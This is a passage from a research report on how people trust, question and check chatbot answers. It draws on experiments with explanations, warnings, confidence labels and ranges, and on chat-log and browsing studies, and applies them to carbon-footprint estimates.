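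| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% (38.2 to 56.5) |
| Why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% (35.8 to 52.5) |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% (34.9 to 52.6) |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% (33.7 to 50.5) |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% (32.2 to 50.3) |

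False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In Palod and colleagues' figures, it was highest with the answer alone. This contradicts their statement that reasoning and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with giving the answer alone. All five intervals overlap heavily, so the ranking could easily change if the study were repeated.

The confusion comes partly from measuring false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people who saw a one-sided explanation would accept 74 right and 58 wrong ones, so 58 of 132 accepted answers, or 44%, would be wrong. People who saw only the answer would accept about 60 right and 54 wrong ones, and 47% of those would be wrong. A one-sided explanation can thus lead people to accept more wrong answers and still reduce measured false trust, because the number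 of right answers they accept rises even more.

In a statistical model that allows for differences between participants, people judged answers more accurately with the for-and-against format than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times higher with a one-sided explanation (p = 0.017). These results give some support to the for-and-against format, but they were two of several comparisons in a small study, so they need repeating. People who saw the AI model's full reasoning were also as accurate overall as those who saw both sides, at about 60%.

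The format would suit footprint figures. A chatbot could write that its figure for a pizza may be too low because it leaves out the oven, or too high because the pizza had only a small handful of mozzarella. Unlike "this is only an estimate", that would give readers something specific to judge.

How an explanation is worded, as well as what it says, can affect readers' confidence in an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

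When Steyvers and colleagues matched the type of explanation to the model's confidence, the gap narrowed for all three models and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers applied the matching rule to results they had already collected, so they did not test a chatbot that changed its tone from one answer to the next. The method also depends on the model's confidence, which is unreliable in some current models.

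### Warnings

Many chatbots print a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether a fuller warning works better for health questions. Of their 500 American participants, 116 saw only that line, under five sample health conversations. The other 384 first read cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a bad health answer. Some read about health-specific risks and others about general ones, and about half also read why language models make such errors.

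People who read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the line, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The average card reader's trust was at about the 33rd percentile of the comparison group. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. Explaining the causes of the errors had no statistically significant effect.

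Zhou and colleagues had expected the cards to make people more confident about when to use AI for health information, but average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without, again not a significant difference. People's decisions may still have changed, because someone can make better or worse decisions while feeling equally sure of them. The study had no measure of reliance that could show whether they did.

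The effect also depended on the task. After reading the cards, people were less comfortable using AI, relative to a web search, for medical questions and for help with a disability or chronic condition. The change was small and not significant for advice on diet, exercise and sleep, the task closest to asking about minutes of healthy life per portion.

The effect on trust would probably be weaker in daily use. Participants had to wait five seconds at each card, rate its importance and write down their thoughts after each set, which people would not do before asking an everyday question. The study also did not test the effect of the usual one-line warning, because every group saw a warning.

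### Confidence labels and percentages

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and answer, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and appeared alone or with one of five additions: a label reading high or low confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, a confidence percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how far experts or sources agreed. People rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

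Before people learned the truth, they trusted the chatbot most when they saw the plain label and least when they saw a percentage, with a gap of 0.13 standard deviations. They also trusted it slightly more with source icons than with percentages. No format led to significantly different trust than showing nothing.

More worryingly, the level of confidence stated had little effect on people's ratings. Across the formats with a confidence statement, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at an average of 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Those who saw percentages were shown either 85% or 30%, a difference that should separate an answer worth using from one worth ignoring. People showed no sign of reacting more strongly to percentages than to the other formats. Van der Bles and colleagues' readers also reacted little when a range doubled in width.

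People also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63 for accuracy. One of the wrong answers recommended five times the usual dose of the blood-pressure drug. After people learned which answers were right, their trust was 1.9 standard deviations higher in chatbots that had been right than in those that had been wrong, and the effect of the formats disappeared. Someone who asks about the footprint of dinner never learns whether the answer was right, so the format may have only its small effect on first impressions.

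### Should a chatbot express uncertainty in words or in numbers?

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* that chatbots should express uncertainty to people in words. Unlike a bare probability, words can describe the competing possibilities, why the chatbot is uncertain between them and what information would help. They would keep numbers for communication between machines, where a program might, for instance, discard every answer below a set confidence level.

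They also worry that people will blindly trust an answer with a high confidence score beside it. They base this on comments from participants in a study by Kapoor and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, which showed people a model's numerical confidence while they answered difficult multiple-choice questions. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that people can't always interpret such numbers reliably. Participants in the study found out the right answer after each question, so they could learn how accurate the model was even without the percentages.

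Most of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed nevertheless preferred percentages to labels, because percentages seemed more exact. They disagreed about what the percentages meant. Some took "85%" as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

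Verbal expressions of uncertainty have problems too. Readers misjudge phrases such as "very likely", and a list of reasons can be boilerplate. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge this second danger and say the possibilities listed should reflect what the model actually treats as likely instead of what usually appears in similar texts. They did not test their case in an experiment, and nobody seems to have compared good verbal explanations of uncertainty with good numerical ones for footprints.

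A confidence percentage is the wrong number for an estimate. "1.37 kg CO2e, 85% confident" is meaningless without a margin, since the chance that a footprint is exactly 1.37 kg is practically zero. A range in kilograms is useful, and words can add what the range can't show, such as the reason for the uncertainty. "About 3 kg, probably between 1.5 and 6, mostly because farms differ" uses both and avoids much of the dispute.

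Kirchhof and colleagues also want chatbots to ask questions when a request is unclear. They cite findings that 56% of the test questions in a set of real Google queries were ambiguous, and that GPT-3.5, now very old, was barely better than chance at spotting ambiguity. "A plate of pasta" is also ambiguous. A good follow-up question would be about whatever changes the footprint most, which is more likely to be the type of cheese or the country than the exact weight.

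### The missing experiment on ranges

No published experiment seems to have compared how lay users use a chatbot's numerical estimate with and without a range, for footprints or similar quantities. A few studies come close.

Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which people answered a question, saw advice from a language model and answered again. Some of the questions were logic problems from the American law-school admission test, and two asked for a numerical estimate. For the estimates, the researchers used the weight of advice:

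weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 1 kg, reads 3 kg and changes their answer to 2 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that held back the direct answer, none of which involved giving a range. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, these measures reduced overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, which also requires people to accept good advice. People with more experience of language models generally thought more highly of the advice but didn't rely on it significantly more. For the estimates, the correlation between experience and reliance was 0.06.

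*Missing Pieces* (2024) reports a field study in which gig drivers used a tool that estimated their earnings and presented the uncertainty in different ways. The drivers received real numerical estimates that mattered to them, though from a decision aid and not a chatbot. The ways of presenting uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly. Stated trust had no significant effect on reliance, measured as whether drivers said they meant to keep relying on the tool at least as much as before. The best-fitting model included how accurate the estimate had seemed. But drivers could compare the estimate with the actual result, which people who ask about a footprint cannot do.

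Li and colleagues' carbon chatbot gave all 20 of its users confidence bounds, and Warren and colleagues' drug answers all contained dose ranges. Neither study had a comparison group without them, so neither can show what effect the bounds or ranges had.

A proper test would need many more people than most of these studies had. Researchers would need about 700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect on trust as small as the one in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments (0.15 standard deviations). The effect on reliance could be larger or smaller.

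### From right-or-wrong questions to estimates

On a trivia question, a person either accepts the AI's answer or doesn't. With an estimate they can move part of the way, and moving part of the way is often correct. If the reader's own guess and the chatbot's figure have independent lognormal errors, and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for the chatbot's figure is:

weight = (reader's error)² ÷ ((reader's error)² + (chatbot's error)²)

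Each error here is the logarithm of the factor within which the estimate is accurate. Suppose someone guesses that a meal emits 0.3 kg CO2e, and such guesses are accurate to within a factor of 10. The chatbot answers 3 kg, and its answers are accurate to within a factor of 3.1, roughly what the best direct estimates in *PCFBench* would support. The weight on the chatbot's answer is then about 0.81. Moving 81% of the way from the guess to that answer on a logarithmic scale gives a revised estimate of about 1.9 kg. If the chatbot were also accurate only to within a factor of 10, the revised estimate would be halfway between the two on that scale, at about 0.95 kg.

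People are unlikely to do this calculation in everyday life, but it shows why a range could be more useful for estimates than a confidence label is for trivia. "3 kg" alone gives readers no way to choose between 1.9 and 0.95 kg. A range gives them one if they respond to its width, but the evidence so far suggests that many don't.

Partial reliance also makes results harder to compare. Bo and colleagues checked how people's confidence changed under different definitions of relying on advice, with cut-offs in the weight of advice from 0.01 to 0.99. A person who moves halfway towards the advice counts as relying on it under the loosest definition but not under the strictest. Percentages such as Kim and colleagues' 68% and 78% therefore have no single equivalent for footprint figures, because the result would depend on the cut-off.

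The benefit of sources is probably the result least likely to carry over in full to footprint figures. One accurate population table is enough to check whether two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A reader who opens a source for a footprint may find a different number, based on another country or system boundary, and reject a reasonable answer. The numbers may also match because the chatbot copied a wrong figure from that source. A link helps more if the chatbot also states what the linked figure includes.

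The persuasive effect of explanations seems more likely to carry over to footprint figures. A list of ingredients with a number beside each looks like a worked calculation, and most readers can't judge the numbers. The size of the effect is unknown, though, because the AI was wrong half the time in both Kim and colleagues' and Palod and colleagues' experiments, and the questions were deliberately hard.

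Studies have found the gap between trust and reliance among NASA researchers editing drafts, people estimating quantities and drivers planning their work, so it probably exists for footprint figures too. No single study is strong enough to show how large the gap is. People may also believe a footprint figure without acting on it. Someone who raises their estimate for a meal from 0.3 to 1.9 kg may still order the same meal, so an experiment that recorded only the revised estimate would miss the choice the figure was meant to inform.

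## Observation of real use: how often people question or check an answer

People in an experiment know that researchers are studying their judgment, so they may examine an answer more carefully than they would at home. Chat logs and browsing records come from ordinary use, where nobody asks people to rate answers. These records cover all kinds of questions, and no study of them seems to have looked specifically at footprint figures.

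### Questioning an answer in the chat

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed two collections of chatbot conversations. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and the researchers used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from April 2023 to October 2025. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them. The researchers paired each answer with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations.

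A language model then identified the 368,644 pairs in which the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it, and labelled each of these replies as checking, challenging or accepting. If a chatbot had estimated the footprint of a plate of pasta at 1.37 kg CO2e, "Where does that number come from?" would be checking, because it asks for grounds without offering another answer. "That's too low, the cheese alone is more" would be challenging. "And with rice?" would be accepting, which only means that the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer.

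Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). One person reviewed a sample without seeing the model's labels and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels. If all the disputed "accepting" replies were checks or challenges, the true rate would be around 40%.

How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of answers. Users who had questioned one answer were also much more likely to question the next.

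| Reply to the previous answer | Accepts the next | Checks it | Challenges it | Doesn't qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting | 65% | 8% | 10% | 17% |
| Checking | 44% | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| Challenging | 40% | 10% | 35% | 15% |

Most of this repetition occurs because some conversations contain a lot of questioning throughout. Shuffling the order of replies within each conversation preserved about four-fifths of the extra checking after a check and three-quarters of the extra challenging after a challenge.

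Very sceptical conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they wanted help with writing (5.2%). Programmers get an error message when their code fails, which gives them a specific reason to question the answer. People get no such signal when a footprint figure is wrong by a factor of three, so 28.7% may be too high for footprints. The sample also leaves out every answer that got no reply, including those to people who ask one question about beef and then leave.

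### What came before a check or a challenge

Biswas and Lin also tested which features of an answer were associated with more questioning, after adjusting for topic, model, answer length and other factors. The table shows how much higher the ratios of checks to acceptances and of challenges to acceptances were when an answer had each feature.

| Feature of the answer | Checks | Challenges |
|---|---|---|
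| Uncertain wording | 10% higher | 4% higher |
| Suggestion to verify | 23% higher | 24% higher |
| Web address | 73% higher | 86% higher |
| Disclaimer | 47% higher | 67% higher |
| Refusal | 83% higher | 109% higher |

Uncertain wording in an answer is associated with only slightly more checking. If 10 in 100 replies would otherwise check the answer, about 11 in 100 would do so when the answer contains uncertain wording. In experiments, readers also hardly noticed the words "about" and "estimated".

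These features may not have caused the questioning. Chatbots probably hedge more on hard questions, which users have more reason to doubt anyway. A web address may appear because a sceptical user has just asked for one. The features were poor predictors of what users did next, scoring 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation together scored 0.59.

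For footprints, the evidence an answer offers is at least as important, because a phrase like "studies show" gives the reader no source to open. About 32% of the answers invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected appeals to authority was right in about two-thirds of the cases that a person reviewed. Allowing for that, such appeals still outnumber web addresses by about 16 to 1. The saved conversations may omit links that users saw on screen, since the ChatGPT and Gemini records have no separate field for sources.

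People may question polished work less. In its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude, each with several exchanges, from one week in January. In the 12% where Claude produced output such as a document, code or an interactive tool, users gave more detailed instructions but were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context. Anthropic suggests that people may see less need to question work that looks finished, but also that they may test it outside the chat or care less about factual precision in such tasks. If the first explanation is right, people could question the same footprint estimates less when a chatbot puts them in a neat report.

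### Opening the source

Browsing records can show whether people open the sources an answer cites. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses records from 900 American adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. Most summaries cited at least three sources, but people clicked on a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

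They also clicked on ordinary search results less often when there was a summary, in 8% of visits compared with 15% without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without. A footprint question would probably have produced a summary, since 60% of searches that began with a word such as "what" or "why" did.

Summaries appear more often for some kinds of search than for others, so the searches themselves might explain the difference. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the same data for the length and form of each search and for differences between people, and summaries were still associated with fewer clicks and more ended sessions. The link with ended sessions was much weaker for searches phrased as questions. People who ask a question often stop once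 they have an answer, whether or not it comes from a summary. The paper's coefficients imply that the odds of ending the session were 20 to 30% higher with a summary for questions, and 60 to 80% higher for other searches.

The 1% figure is probably somewhat too low. Pew's researchers repeated the searches in April to see which links appeared, and some results may have changed by then. They also counted only the first three sources in each summary. On a phone, the sources may stay hidden until the user taps "Show more". But even if the researchers missed half the clicks, people would have opened a source in only 2% of visits.

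*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. In 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT, nobody followed such a link from ChatGPT during the ten months.

This comparison may understate how curious ChatGPT users are, because many sessions involve no web search and some requests, such as for a poem, produce no sources to open. People may also visit a site to shop or use an online tool rather than to check an answer. The rate was among the lowest when the surrounding browsing was mostly on reference sites, which is probably the closest match to a footprint question. Over the ten months, the overall monthly rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% as OpenAI gave more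 users access to web search. ChatGPT has changed a lot since July 2025, and the rate may have risen further.

People also check answers without using the chatbot's links. In an experiment for *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a browser extension recorded the pages that participants opened while answering questions with a chatbot's help. Of the pages that weren't AI tools, participants reached only 1% through links from the chatbot. Click rates on cited sources can therefore greatly understate how much people check.

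### Using an answer despite doubts

Two small studies looked at work tasks, where a wrong number could cost money or distort a policy, but neither observed people doing their actual jobs.

In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people from two universities, 18 of them from computer science, answered questions about an invented factory. One task was to find the cutting machine that wasted the most money on energy while idle. Each person did two tasks with a GPT-4o chatbot and two with a dashboard of charts and tables.

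Twelve people rated the chatbot more useful than the dashboard, and two rated the dashboard more useful. When Figliè and colleagues asked which they would use if they needed to be confident, 18 chose the dashboard, two chose both and nobody chose the chatbot alone. Yet participants "often used chatbot outputs to complete the task while still expressing doubts". The researchers don't report how many people did this or how often. The chatbot was clearly more accurate in one of the four tasks, so using its answers wasn't necessarily a mistake.

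Some participants tested an answer by asking again, as Fowler did with ChatGPT Health. Several said they trusted the dashboard more because it let them see the underlying values.

The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and computer science students probably know more than most people about how chatbots fail. One of the researchers holds a senior position at the company that makes the dashboard. The study suggests that people can doubt an answer and use it anyway, but it doesn't show how common this is among people asking about dinner.

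In the other study, *SpheriCity*, Qayyum, Werner and colleagues (2026) built and tested a chatbot that cites its sources by page. It answers questions using 36 reports on waste and materials in cities, about 2,800 pages in total. The software stores each passage's page number with its text, which makes invented page numbers less likely. Six sustainability experts each spent about two hours or more rating three versions of prepared answers to 13 questions. They did not chat with the system.

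The experts put more trust in answers that cited a report and page, but they noticed misplaced and misattributed content. Some answers treated Florida as a city. Others used the report on Athens, Georgia, to answer questions about a group of cities that doesn't include Athens, or placed Panama City in Southeast Asia. Qayyum and colleagues mention invented page numbers as another possible error, but they did not measure how often these occurred, and none of the comments they quote describes one.

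A correct page number can thus accompany a claim that misuses the page. The experts could recognise these errors because they knew the subject. A lay reader might spot the mistake about Panama City but would be much less likely to notice that a footprint figure for cheese came from the wrong country or left out processing. The six experts were also recruited through the researchers' professional network and had volunteered for a long session of judging answers. Their results can therefore show what kinds of error an expert may catch, but not how often even experts would catch them in a normal working day.

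### What logs cannot show

If someone reads that a plate of pasta emits 1.37 kg CO2e and replies "And with rice?", Biswas and Lin's method would label the reply as accepting, regardless of what the person believes or how much they rely on the figure. One person who sends that reply might believe the figure. Another might think it is nonsense but want to compare the two dishes. A third might have just looked it up in another tab, and a fourth might have already decided to have rice.

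Asking "Are you sure?" in the chat also counts as scrutiny, but it sends the question back to the system that produced the figure. Models tend to be overconfident in their own answers, so a second answer from the same model is weak evidence that the first was right. The 28.7% therefore measures how often people visibly question an answer, and the share who get independent confirmation could be higher or lower.

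Connecting the logs to beliefs and actions would require a different study. Researchers could ask a random sample of users, soon after a footprint answer, what they thought the true figure was and whether they had checked the answer, and later ask what they had bought or eaten. The first questions might make people more sceptical, so some users would have to be asked only the later one.

### Caveats and sources that depend on the reader

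By a rough calculation, few readers avoid an AI's error by opening a link. When the AI was wrong in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who clicked on a source were right 13 percentage points more often than those who had sources but didn't click. If clicking caused the whole difference, and 5.4% of readers clicked, as in Shi and colleagues' ChatGPT sessions, opening links would lead about seven more in every thousand readers of a wrong answer to the right one. At Pew's rate of 1%, it would help about one.

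Links can still help readers who never open them. The few people who do may report an error that affects everyone else, and a model that has to find a source may give a better figure.

A warning to "check important information" can improve accuracy only if the reader checks. Not checking is often reasonable. Someone mildly curious about a meal's footprint has little to gain from spending twenty minutes comparing databases, and may not be able to tell which one is right. A person worried about their heart has much more reason to check, and can ask a doctor.

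For everyday footprint questions, a chatbot should therefore accompany the number with its range, what it includes and the main reason it could be wrong. Readers may still ignore this information, as many ignored the width of ranges in experiments, but they wouldn't have to open another page to see it. The link can then serve the minority who want to check the details.
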